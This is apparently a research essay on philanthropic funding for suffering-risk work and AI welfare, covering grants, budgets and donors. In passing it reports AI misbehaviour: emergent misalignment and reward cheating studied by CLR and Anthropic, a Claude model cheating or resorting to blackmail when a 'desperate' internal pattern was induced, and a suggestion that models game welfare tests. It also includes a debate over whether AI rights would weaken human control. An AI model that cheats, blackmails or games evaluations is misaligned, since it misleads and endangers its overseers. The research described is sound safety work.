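In its 2018 plan, Open Philanthropy wrote that, "from a practical perspective", preventing a future filled with suffering was a much narrower target than preventing extinction. It also thought that a donor with this aim would have to rely even more heavily on speculation about the distant future. As stated, this is an argument about tractability, meaning how much difference a dollar can make, but Open Philanthropy gave no estimate to support it.

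Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving. For the first donor, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth 0.89 units. Cutting the chance that a surviving civilisation turns out terribly from 1% to 0.9% is worth almost the same, 0.8 × 0.001 × 1,100 = 0.88. If the second improvement costs five times as much, this donor should fund the first. For the suffering-focused donor, the second is worth about 8 units and the first is worth slightly less than nothing, so no difference in cost would justify choosing the first. The remark about a narrow target can therefore settle the question only for people who already place a high value on a large future.

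Values also shaped what Open Philanthropy counted as long-termist. It defined a long-termist partly as someone who gives reasonably high weight to creating happy people who would otherwise not exist, and it measured long-termist grants by their effect on the odds of an enlightened and robust civilisation. Turning a terrible future into an empty or mediocre one would not improve those odds, so the measure would have missed part of the benefit of reducing s-risks even if Open Philanthropy had come to think they were easy to reduce.

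### From volunteers to a London institute

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) grew out of a Swiss student group. The EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* dates CLR's founding to July 2013, when it was called the Foundational Research Institute. Volunteers did all the work that year, and the institute spent $28,422 in 2014, according to CLR's *Transparency* (2026). It coined the term "s-risk" in 2016, moved to London in 2019 and took its present name in March 2020. It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until it became an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

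The table's earlier figures come from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and include the 2021 budget from its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* (2020). The later figures come from the regulator, in the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | $28,422 |
| 2020 | – | $994,000 (budget) |
| 2021 | – | $1.83 million (budget) |
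| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |

CLR spent roughly a hundred times as much in 2024 as in 2014. A handful of funders paid for this growth, which was fast for a cause with no dedicated budget at the largest donor.

### A grant with an unusual purpose

Open Philanthropy funded some of this work. Its *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019) records a grant of $1 million over two years, awarded that July, for some of the foundation's research and general operations. Open Philanthropy shared the aim of preventing suffering but had felt "ambivalent" about the foundation's record. It thought speculative work focused on suffering could do harm if communicated carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and others in the field to emphasise goals that people with different values share.

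Until 2018, researchers on s-risks had hardly worked with researchers on extinction. In 2019 CLR and Nick Beckstead, one of the two Open Philanthropy staff who investigated the grant, developed two sets of communication guidelines. In his set, Beckstead asked other long-termists to mention the beliefs and priorities of people worried about s-risks. In its set, CLR asked its own side to discuss pessimistic views of the future with more nuance, stress moral uncertainty and cooperation, and anticipate misunderstandings. CLR wanted anyone who came to the subject through its writings to share its commitment against violence. Such care is needed because a reckless reader might take the arithmetic above as a reason to welcome the end of civilisation.

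CLR also did less public moral advocacy and more research. It did this in response to feedback from other long-termists, though it said it considered the research more pressing anyway.

In terms of the score model, Open Philanthropy feared that some s-risk work would score below zero, and it paid to improve that work instead of rejecting all s-risk work. CLR expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example. Open Philanthropy classified the grant as support for the effective altruism community, so s-risks received money but had no separate budget line in its accounts.

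### The committed donor

A more sympathetic funder appeared at about the same time. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023) describes a Swiss nonprofit that began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. Earlier versions of the Polaris entry put its equity at about $45 million in late 2020 and $550 million in September 2021, mostly in assets that were hard to sell. By July 2022 it had about $200 million. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) lists investments in the first two funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic and about $30 million in grants in 2025.

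Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advised this donor on its grants, and the donor promised to pay roughly its "fair share" of CLR's costs. That meant about $1.24 million in 2021, according to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, which warned that CLR might struggle to keep operating at the same level without this support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the evaluation of grants for donors such as Jaan Tallinn, owed CLR another 1.2 million Swiss francs, or about $1.3 million. Without the money owed by these two funders, CLR's net assets were only 602,000 francs.

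The donor gave far more to a related field, research on getting AI systems to cooperate. In 2021 it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports this research, and $3 million to a laboratory in the same field at Carnegie Mellon University. In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR counted its advice to the donor as a contribution to the field's growth. The accounts of s-risk organisations therefore omit much of the money that people worried about s-risks have influenced. Because CLR advised the donor, the donor's grants to CLR are also weak evidence of what an independent funder would think of its work.

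Despite this donor's support, CLR cut its planned 2023 budget by 30% at the end of 2022, after "recent events" that presumably included the collapse of FTX. Staff took voluntary pay cuts to stretch its reserves to six months. The emergency seems to have passed quickly. In 2023, CLR's income exceeded its spending by about £1 million, and it spent more than in 2022.

### Where the money stood in 2025 and 2026

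By late 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was trying to grow again after a difficult year. Its executive director had stepped down in January, its research director had left in August, and staff losses had forced it to neglect much of its community work. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR sought $400,000 to hire up to three experimental researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, to pay for computing, and to keep a year's reserves.

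The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $200,000 for CLR in 2025 and $362,000 in 2026, about 0.6% of its funding in each year. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the 2025 total at $34.33 million, about $29 million of it for AI. The fund expected its main 2026 round to pay out $63.64 million.

Tallinn supplied $207,000 of the $362,000 and Dustin Moskovitz supplied $155,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is fairly close to the independent grantmaker Moskovitz once considered endowing, because a changing group of independent assessors recommends its grants, guided by the donors' priorities. In the same round, $3,011,000 of Moskovitz's money went to Lightcone Infrastructure, whose head had complained in 2024 that it could no longer get grants from Good Ventures. A cause outside a donor's main programme may therefore still get some of that donor's money when other people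 choose the grants.

As of October 2026, CLR named four institutional donors: Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. It did not disclose the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it still depends on Macroscopic Ventures.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a smaller group, said in its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that all its money came from individuals, though it was exploring outside grants. It wanted to raise $200,000 for 2026, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff, and needed half of that to keep its key people.

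### Work that AI safety funders can support

CLR now has two main lines of research, both of which make sense to a funder who has never heard of s-risks. The first is on the "personas", or characters, that AI models take on. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, can start to act maliciously in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. CLR contributed to the paper that introduced this phenomenon, then led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training. The model is then more likely to learn the behaviour as a response to that request than as a general habit. Anthropic later found that the technique helped to stop models from cheating on tasks and to prevent the wider misalignment that such cheating can cause.

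The second line of research concerns bargaining. Two AI systems that negotiate for rival states may carry out destructive threats if the talks fail. The states could agree beforehand that both systems will treat some harmless target as seriously as the real one, and that any threat will fall on the harmless target. If the systems bargain exactly as before, they will reach agreement just as often, but a breakdown will do much less damage. Researchers call this a safe Pareto improvement, because neither side can end up worse off than under the old arrangement. But the systems might bargain differently. A system that regarded the new threats as bluffs might take more risks, or its opponent might refuse to accept the substitute. CLR has been studying when AI systems would fail to use such arrangements by default and when efforts to promote them might backfire.

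In its appeal for 2023, CLR gave donors several reasons to support it even if they didn't prioritise s-risks. It worked on conflict between AI systems, which could be disastrous by almost anyone's standards. It also investigated unusual problems in decision theory and trained junior researchers who went on to other long-termist organisations. CLR described its field as "AI safety" but acknowledged that its work differed a good deal from most AI alignment research. Macroscopic Ventures has a similar public profile. The EA Forum describes its aims as reducing existential risks from conflict and from misuse by malevolent people, and improving AI welfare, without mentioning s-risks.

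This framing has clearly helped. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and other leading groups were among the 21 people at a 2019 CLR workshop, which participants rated about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. The framing is also accurate in one important respect, because a war between AI systems would be bad both for people who want civilisation to survive and for those who want to prevent suffering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left CLR for OpenAI, called AI cooperation and s-risk reduction high priorities "almost regardless of your values".

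The drawback is that another field's funders start to influence which projects get chosen. Suppose a study of spite in AI models scores 1.6 by an s-risk donor's standard and 0.4 by an AI safety donor's, while a broader study of AI personas scores 0.6 and 1.1. The AI safety donor will pay only for the broader study, so a group that depends on that donor will do that one, even though the study of spite would serve the group's own purpose more than twice as well.

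CLR does not seem to have gone that far. In 2025 it was testing whether training models on zero-sum games makes them behave spitefully. Grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute supported this research. But CLR's main donor had also made the $15 million commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation, so some of this support may have come indirectly from the same donor.

Topics with no obvious connection to AI safety are at greater risk of neglect. CLR's 2019 research agenda left out several subjects it described as very important, including cruelty by malevolent people, rights for digital minds and the governance of space, because they were outside its scope. Malevolence became a separate focus in 2021, but the current programmes address it mainly through work on the personas of AI models.

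A field that describes itself as part of another also recruits few supporters of its own. In 2022, CLR had individual contact with over 150 people who might contribute to its mission, and thought that five to ten could become really valuable. It blamed its slow growth partly on how carefully it talked about s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) has kept the explicit label and publishes free books and essays on the ethics of suffering. Its budget is much smaller than CLR's, but CLR is older, does expensive technical work and had a rich donor that it advised, so the difference doesn't show that openness reduces funding.

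### Are the questions too hard to act on?

A sceptic could say that the field is small because nobody knows what to do about s-risks, and its early record gives some support to this view. CLR also runs a fund for outside researchers. One grantee, Wild Animal Initiative, published a post on how to design interventions for the long term. In 2019 the fund made six grants worth $221,306 and left about $600,000 unspent, partly because CLR could not fill a grantmaking post. A year later it had made three more grants and still held $576,879. CLR said that open application rounds had not been very valuable and that it needed to do more groundwork itself before expanding its grants. Lack of money was not the main obstacle for outside projects in those years.

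There are other signs of difficulty. CLR fell short of its own goals for written research in 2019, and a series of posts in 2022 about when technical work can reduce AI conflict attracted little engagement. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, wrote a lukewarm testimonial to support CLR's appeal for 2023. He would have endorsed CLR more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he considered obvious dead ends. But he was glad somebody was doing the work, since nobody else was trying, and thought any progress deserved praise.

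Low published output is hard to interpret because CLR keeps much of its research private. It believes that drawing attention to s-risks could do harm, presumably because describing the outcomes people most want to prevent might help someone make threats. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves outside donors unable to tell whether the group is productive.

CLR's researchers reply that the cause is more tractable than it sounds, at least for conflict. A few companies build the most powerful AI systems, and they might make bargaining failures less likely by coordinating on certain features of those systems. This work doesn't require predicting the whole future. CLR spent part of 2025 drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make safe Pareto improvements more likely, and planned to turn them into practical requests in 2026.

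The research on personas makes this reply more convincing than it was in 2020, since other laboratories have taken up the problem and tested the remedy. That success shows that the field's researchers can produce useful AI safety work, but it is weaker evidence that they can reduce s-risks, because a model that cheats less may be no less likely to carry out a threat. CLR is still working out when it would be safe to apply its work on personas and bargaining. The bargaining proposals could be tested more directly. A company could adopt one, put its systems through thousands of simulated negotiations and check whether they made the same demands as before and did less damage when talks broke down.

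## Who pays for AI welfare work now, and by what standard is it judged?

AI companies already test whether their models have anything like welfare and, if so, how the models are faring. Nobody knows whether any AI system can feel. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that no available test can settle the question and that the evidence for and against conscious machines is weak, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*. Even so, donors with quite different priorities can each have a reason to care about the answer.

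A near-termist might care about AI welfare because the possible moral patients exist now or could exist within a few years. A donor who already gives weight to hens has accepted that being nonhuman doesn't alone rule them out. A long-termist might care because companies can copy software much faster than farmers can breed chickens. Two editors of the Digital Minds Newsletter surveyed 67 experts in 2025, who expected digital minds' total capacity for welfare to expand rapidly once such minds existed.

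Some of the work also bears on AI safety, and even a donor who cares only about people has reason to care about it. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs several funds, mostly for work on catastrophic risks. Its 2026 *Request for Proposals* warned that people who wrongly credit AI systems with moral status could suffer economic and psychological harm.

### Four kinds of project

These reasons apply unevenly to the projects that people actually propose. The table is a rough guide to how the buckets would treat them.

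| Kind of work | Who would value it | Which bar it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Research on consciousness and preferences | Animal-inclusive and long-termist donors, science funders | Animal-inclusive, because nobody can say how many minds a dollar helps; catastrophic risk, because the answer may not make anyone safer |
| Welfare tests on current models | Animal-inclusive donors, AI safety funders | Long-termist, because companies soon replace the models |
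| Law and governance | Long-termists, human-centric donors | Near-termist, because the benefits may come late; AI safety, where the score could be negative |
| Field-building | All of them, a little | Any of them, because the benefits depend on what the recruits go on to do |

Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model, a good example of consciousness research, rates AI systems on more than 200 indicators drawn from 13 competing theories. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports that current language models scored well above a 1960s chatbot but far below humans. These results are informative, but a manager of farm animal grants could not use them to estimate how much good a dollar would do.

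The calculation for shrimp started with the number of animals a grant would reach, but for AI even the equivalent number is unclear. If a model holds a million conversations in a day, a grant could reach one possible patient or a million, depending on whether the patient is the model or the conversation. Longview's open questions include whether an AI system's identity, if it has one, lies in the character it plays, the model's numerical weights or the hardware. A manager can't sensibly compare an AI project with cage-free campaigns while estimates of its reach differ by a factor of a million.

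Tests on current models have a stronger case for AI safety funding. Anthropic's researchers found 171 patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and affect what the model does. Inducing the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to cheat on tasks or resort to blackmail, and inducing "calm" had the opposite effect. The researchers did not claim that Claude feels desperate, but knowing what triggers blackmail is useful to an AI safety funder whether or not it does. A test that shows only whether a model seems content is much less useful to that funder. A long-termist would have to value the method or the precedent, because the model itself will soon be out of use.

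Legal work could have the widest range of scores. Societies may soon make lasting choices about the position of AI systems, which is a good long-termist reason to study the options early. But J Bostock argued in a LessWrong post that granting what AI systems ask for, such as memory, privacy and protection for their values, would dismantle the tools people need to control them. The AI safety group Redwood Research argued in its first podcast episode that protections could make people safer by encouraging AI systems to cooperate. A campaign for those rights would score below zero in an AI safety bucket if Bostock is right, but might qualify for funding if Redwood is. Studying legal options without campaigning for any of them carries less of this risk, and Longview prefers open-minded research to advocacy.

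*Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* gives a more general reason for doubt. It began with the expectation that digital minds might be a top-tier cause, but concluded that the ways to influence the outcome might be weaker than they had seemed, however large the stakes. If so, these projects would deserve low scores under every worldview, and arranging budgets better would not help them.

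None of Coefficient Giving's four worldviews mentions digital minds. The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends concern to "non-human animals", which does not include chatbots. The Global Catastrophic Risk worldview would cover AI welfare where it affects human safety, but a donor would have to stretch it to cover harm to the AI systems themselves. A science programme could pay for consciousness research as a contribution to knowledge, and a health programme could pay for studies of how chatbots affect their users' mental health, but in both cases any benefit to the AI systems would be a by-product.

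### Money from the AI safety budget

Open Philanthropy once funded AI welfare work through its AI programme. Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) records a grant of $210,552, awarded in September 2021, for research on AI consciousness and moral patienthood. Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, received a companion grant of $237,931. The two grants, which totalled about $448,000, supported postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops. Open Philanthropy filed both under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence".

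The label doesn't prove that staff expected the research to make AI safer. The AI team may have known the field best. The arrangement depended on the donor's goodwill, and in June 2024 Good Ventures ruled out funding research on digital minds, partly because Moskovitz thought it could confuse the public about AI safety. Rethink Priorities may have lost funding for such work as a result, but by early 2026 its AI Cognition Initiative had launched the Digital Consciousness Model.

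Other donors entered the field about a year after the exclusion. Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* invited applications on behalf of Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The newsletter called it the first large-scale funding call for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Longview worked mainly on catastrophic risks, The Navigation Fund had rescued several animal charities, and Macroscopic Ventures had long supported research on suffering risks. A cause that each of them valued to some degree could attract all three, much as project A would under the joint rule. The funders did not explain in the public call how they would split the cost.

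In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was now willing to support work on digital minds if Open Philanthropy recommended it. His staff were "still figuring out where that work should slot in" and had not decided whether to invite public applications. He did not consider Good Ventures' new position a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was working more with other donors and wanted to hear about promising projects even if they did not suit Good Ventures.

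More than a year later, Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have announced an AI welfare programme, budget or call for proposals. It divides its AI work into technical safety research, governance and policy, capacity building, and special projects for the possibility that transformative AI arrives soon. Staff could place AI welfare grants under several of these headings, as they did in 2021, and they may have made some without publicity. But in spring 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised for more than ten new staff on its catastrophic risk teams, which it described as "acutely capacity-constrained". Teams this short of staff have little reason to look for grants to make in a field that none of them is responsible for.

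Money is less of a constraint. Those teams expected to allocate about $1 billion in 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving had promised $160 million to an AI alignment non-profit founded the month before. Coefficient Giving could match everything donors now spend on AI welfare with a tiny fraction of that sum.

### Longview's two rounds

The 2025 call offered funding for applied projects, research fellowships, and fellowships for people changing careers. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offered salaries of $55,000 to $100,000 a year through a university, or $80,000 to $125,000 paid directly. Under Longview's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, which covered the applied projects, new organisations might also receive free operational support.

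Longview kept the same three parts in 2026 and raised the top fellowship rates to $120,000 and $150,000. It expected most project grants to start at between $50,000 and $2 million but would consider other amounts. A $2 million grant would cover about half of Wild Animal Initiative's annual budget, which is a lot for a field as young as AI welfare.

The second call also had somewhat different priorities. Longview wanted more research on valence, meaning whether a system experiences anything as good or bad, because people had put far more effort into whether AI systems are conscious at all. A conscious system with no good or bad experiences might have no welfare to protect. Longview also asked for studies of whether models can report accurately on their own internal states, and of how AI agents might trade with one another. It was less likely to fund philosophy of mind with no bearing on practical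 questions. It hoped to involve religious scholars and researchers in more countries.

Longview doesn't appear to have published a list of awards or a total for either round. It shares information about its grantees on request, and Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says that reports on its private funds go only to the donors. This lets Longview use those funds for confidential or unusually risky projects, but it prevents outsiders from seeing which proposals met its standard.

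Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund*, an appeal to large donors, describes about $2.5 million in projects that staff had vetted and that were ready to start but had no funding. This is the only public clue to the results of the 2025 round. Suffering-risk research had the opposite problem in 2019, when the Center on Long-Term Risk could not spend all the money it had for outside researchers. Longview's figure deserves some caution, because a fundraiser has an interest in making a waiting list sound impressive. Longview also says its main bottleneck is the small number of people in the field. Both claims could be true if the few people available had more good plans than the donors had budgeted for.

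The funders have changed since then. The Navigation Fund transferred its share of this work to the Astera Institute, a science organisation. The work stayed under some of the same leadership, since Astera lists Seemay Chou as both president of its foundation and chairperson of The Navigation Fund. The 2026 call named neither Astera nor Macroscopic Ventures as a partner, although either could still be contributing. Applications closed on 24 July, and Longview doesn't appear to have announced the results by early December.

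### A fund for the far future

Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages Longview's Digital Sentience Fund, aims to make the long-term future go well if people avoid an AI takeover, rather than to make today's AI systems better off. He makes only grants with a fairly direct connection to the wellbeing of AI systems. He also considers whether a grant would make a takeover less likely, but gives this less weight.

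He explained this in reply to a critic who thought the fund wasn't focused enough on the long run. The critic wanted researchers to start with the very distant future, when self-copying spacecraft might fill the universe with minds of some kind, and work backwards to what people should do now. The critic thought general field-building had almost no value, because most recruits would study whether AI systems are conscious or how to improve their welfare in the short term, and doubted that Longview could steer them to more important questions later.

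Another participant replied that the kinds of minds people build in large numbers will probably depend on a political decision. The best preparation would therefore be a community with a reputation for good research, relationships with the people who will make that decision and some basic norms about how humans treat AI. On this view, asking whether near-future systems are conscious is part of the long-term work. The critic admitted that they had no settled alternative and knew of no excellent projects that Longview had overlooked.

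The reply gives a plausible reason for a long-termist to fund field-building, but nobody in the exchange had evidence that early research communities shape such decisions. The whole exchange was also about the long-termist bar. Longview asks applicants for a near- or medium-term path to concrete effects, but the fund's manager sees near-term effects mainly as a route to better long-term ones. Longview also favours applicants who understand how digital minds relate to catastrophic risks from AI.

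The choice of standard could matter a lot for some projects. Suppose a technique for sparing current models from distress scores 0.9 for a near-termist who gives AI systems moral weight and 0.2 for a long-termist. Its total is 1.1, so it would qualify under the joint rule, but a long-termist fund would turn it down. No large near-termist fund appears to have a budget for AI welfare.

Freitas-Groff has said he is most excited about work that looks good under several worldviews, so his decisions may be closer to the joint rule than his stated goal suggests.

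Small donors have fewer choices, and someone with $500 for AI welfare would have to choose an organisation directly. Longview offers access to the Digital Sentience Fund to people who give more than $100,000. Longview's public fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, but it concentrates on catastrophic risks, and its six grants that year funded work in areas such as AI policy, arms control and biological misuse.

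### Work inside the companies

Anthropic has done more on AI welfare than any other AI company. It hired Kyle Fish to work on the subject, ran a related fellowship programme, and gave Claude a way to leave distressing conversations. It also invited Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies AI welfare, to assess one of its models, and in 2026 it published welfare assessments of several more.

The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 described "answer thrashing", in which the model switched back and forth between answers in apparent distress. Anthropic's researchers found activity inside the model associated with panic, anxiety and frustration. Opus 4.6 also had a less positive impression of its situation than the previous model did, and asked for a say in decisions. Eleos and a clinical psychiatrist helped assess a later model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic called the "most psychologically settled" model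 it had trained. Claude Fable 5 gave similar results but was unusually sceptical of its own reports, and asked researchers to check them against its internal states.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Fable 5 seemed markedly happier, by measurements of its internal activity, once it realised that the welfare team was asking. He took this as a sign that models are learning to do well on welfare tests. A milder explanation is that the model was responding to considerate questions as it would in any friendly conversation. Either way, an interview may be a poor guide to how the model fares the rest of the time.

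AI companies can look inside their models and change how they train them, which foundations cannot do. They can judge welfare work by whether it is worth the expense to the company, given its effects on safety, products and reputation. They don't have to show that a welfare test does more good than a cage-free campaign. A company might value an accurate warning sign, but it also has an interest in reporting that its models are content.

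Companies can also stop work they do voluntarily. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported that early in 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, a promise not to train any model until it could guarantee sufficient safeguards. Critics saw this as putting competition ahead of principle. Anthropic has not made a comparable retreat on welfare, but the episode is a reason not to treat a company's programme as permanent funding.

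Among other companies, Google DeepMind has hired people to work on these questions, and two of its researchers have written about how society might handle deep disagreement over AI consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of conscious AI and urged developers not to build systems that seem to be persons. Robert Long of Eleos replied that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future.

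### How much money is there?

Nobody appears to publish a total, so any figure is a rough estimate. In 2025 Freitas-Groff wrote that only a few dozen people worked full-time on these questions. The field has since gained at least two organisations, Reciprocal Research and Cambridge Digital Minds, and Eleos has been hiring. If donors now pay for 40 to 100 full-time workers at $125,000 to $200,000 each, including travel, computing and overheads, they spend between $5 million and $20 million a year, with $10 million as a reasonable middle guess.

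Longview's overall size fits that range. In 2025 it directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects on AI, nuclear weapons and other subjects, so it probably gave a new field like AI welfare no more than several million. If the middle guess is right, donors spend about 1% as much on AI welfare as Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risk teams planned to allocate in 2026. The number of workers is the weakest part of the estimate, and many of them are part-time fellows or academics whose universities pay them.

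The estimate leaves out what companies spend on their own staff and computing, which they don't disclose. It also depends on what counts as AI welfare work. Daily Nous' *Large Grant for Artificial Cognition Project* (2025) reports that the Swiss National Science Foundation awarded just over $2 million to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz to study how far people should think of AI systems in cognitive terms. That question is related to AI welfare, and the grant could reasonably be counted or left out. Astera plans to spend over $600 million in ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. Counting all of it would raise the yearly total from about $10 million to about $70 million, though most of that money would go to brain science.

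Donations from new AI fortunes could soon far exceed these sums. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, and about half of its employees take part in a donation-matching scheme. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, non-profits are already preparing to expand.

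Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, one-thousandth of that spending would be $37 million, more than AI welfare now receives from all philanthropy. Smith also describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, so its choice of budgets may influence far more money than Good Ventures' own.

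None of these donors appears to have made a large public commitment to AI welfare. Anthropic has mentioned the effects of AI on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and plans to continue much of its other public-benefit work, including AI safety research, inside the company. New donors may also want to avoid ridicule. Olson notes that the White House has attacked effective altruism by pointing to its less conventional concerns, including animal welfare. Berger told Smith that being seen as weird was a disadvantage, but he thought philanthropy was well suited to causes with a strong ethical argument but without majority support.

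### Is AI welfare still an orphan?

The field of AI welfare no longer fits the definition of an orphan cause. Longview has a dedicated AI welfare fund, with a grantmaker to run it, and has held two rounds of applications. Several non-profits specialise in the work, and at least one large AI company funds its own. The field was much closer to being an orphan in June 2024, because its most likely large funder had just ruled it out and there was no call for proposals comparable to Longview's.

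AI welfare still seems to fall between budgets at Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures has lifted its prohibition on funding this work, but no team appears to have taken responsibility for finding projects, and none of the four worldviews clearly includes them. A good applicant might get a grant from the AI safety budget if the project also makes people safer.

Work meant only to make current models better off is in the weakest position for funding. AI safety funders have little reason to pay for it unless it changes how models behave, and the main philanthropic fund judges it largely by its effect on the long-term future. AI companies can do the work themselves, but they decide how much to spend and which results to publish.

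## What do the earlier cases suggest for AI welfare, and where do they mislead?

Wild animals, invertebrates and suffering risks are the closest available precedents for AI welfare, though imperfect ones. All four causes are young, small and strange to most people, and they have had many of the same donors. The table compares them as of late 2026.

| Cause | Buckets it touches | Concrete intervention? | Major donors | What happened when one left | Who stepped in |
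|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal welfare | Animal-inclusive; weakly long-termist | None in wide use; rodent contraception comes closest | One | The main charity kept its staff but cut grants to outside researchers | The Navigation Fund, through 2026 |
| Invertebrate welfare | Animal-inclusive | Stunning for shrimp; very little for insects | Two | Shrimp work continued; some insect research lost money | The Navigation Fund and the EA Animal Welfare Fund |
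| Suffering risks | Long-termist, including AI safety | A training remedy that AI companies have tested; untested bargaining proposals | One main donor, several smaller | No main donor left, but the largest group cut its planned budget by 30% after FTX collapsed | Nobody needed to; income soon recovered |
| AI welfare | All of them, a little | A few cheap measures of unknown benefit | Longview and the donors behind it, plus Anthropic's own spending | Good Ventures ruled the field out in 2024, before it had grown, and reopened it in 2025 | Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures |

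### What the cases support

Organisations with time to adjust survived the loss of their main donor. Shrimp Welfare Project depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. Its grants totalled $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy and $430,000 from EA Funds, according to a list in a comment on *How much funding do invertebrate welfare organizations get?* (Eevee, 2024). But its last Open Philanthropy grant ran until the end of 2025, a year and a half after the announcement, which left plenty of time to find a replacement.

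The rescues preserved what already existed but did little for growth. Wild Animal Initiative planned to spend about as much in 2025 as the year before, but it cut its budget for outside grants from $2 million to $670,000 because it doubted it could sustain the grants. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, The Navigation Fund would make no further grants in the field until at least 2027. Open Philanthropy had also supported several scientists who study insect sentience. The Arthropoda Foundation took over fundraising for them, but wrote in reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that it had not yet replaced everything they lost. In both fields, outside researchers were the most vulnerable to funding cuts. AI welfare relies heavily on fellows and part-time academics, so a donor's exit would probably hurt them most.

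The shrimp case also suggests that donors like results they can count. Anthropic now lets Claude leave distressing conversations, so donors could count how often it does, but nobody knows whether leaving prevents any distress. The evidence for shrimp stunning is thin too, but a camera can at least show whether a stunned shrimp starts moving again.

The earlier cases don't show that appealing to several worldviews causes neglect. The two animal causes belonged mainly to one worldview, and Good Ventures stopped funding them for reasons of conviction and attention. In AI welfare, three donors with different priorities jointly backed the first large call for proposals.

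Even the supported lessons rest on very little evidence. Good Ventures made one decision in 2024 that affected three of the four causes, and The Navigation Fund made one commitment that rescued both animal causes, so there is only one exit and one rescue to learn from. Without the rescue, the lesson might have been that small fields collapse when their main donor leaves. Macroscopic Ventures supports both suffering-risk research and AI welfare, so those two cases aren't independent either.

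### Where AI welfare differs

Shrimp farmers had little reason to pay for stunners, so a charity bought them. AI companies, however, can pay for welfare measures themselves and adopt them quickly. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) of Microsoft AI disapprovingly recounts one example. When Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences, then gave it a blog because it had asked to go on sharing its reflections. A donor who pays for something a company would have done anyway achieves nothing, so philanthropy can add most where companies won't act or shouldn't judge themselves, such as in checking their claims about their models' welfare.

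Developers also have considerable influence over their systems' preferences. In *Open strategic questions for digital minds*, Lucius Caviola tentatively suggests creating only digital minds that are content to serve at first, and leaving minds that want self-determination for later. He also asks whether it is ethical to give a being such preferences. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, would rather avoid the problem by building "qualiaphobic" networks, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If either approach worked, a few design decisions could matter more than decades of later reform. Animal charities have no comparable opportunity, although they have a better idea of what they are trying to change.

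An AI system can describe how it feels, which a shrimp can't, but its descriptions may not be good evidence. Suleyman points out that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls its moral status uncertain, so Claude is repeating its training when it expresses that uncertainty. David Reinstein raised a deeper problem in a comment on *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*. Even if part of a system feels something, the part that produces its answers may have no access to that feeling. Getting an answer shows little, since a magic 8 ball will also give one if someone asks whether it likes being shaken. Noah Birnbaum, who wrote the post, hopes that researchers can make models' reports about themselves more reliable by training them on questions whose answers are already known. That might make models more accurate about their own workings, but it wouldn't settle whether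 those workings include feelings.

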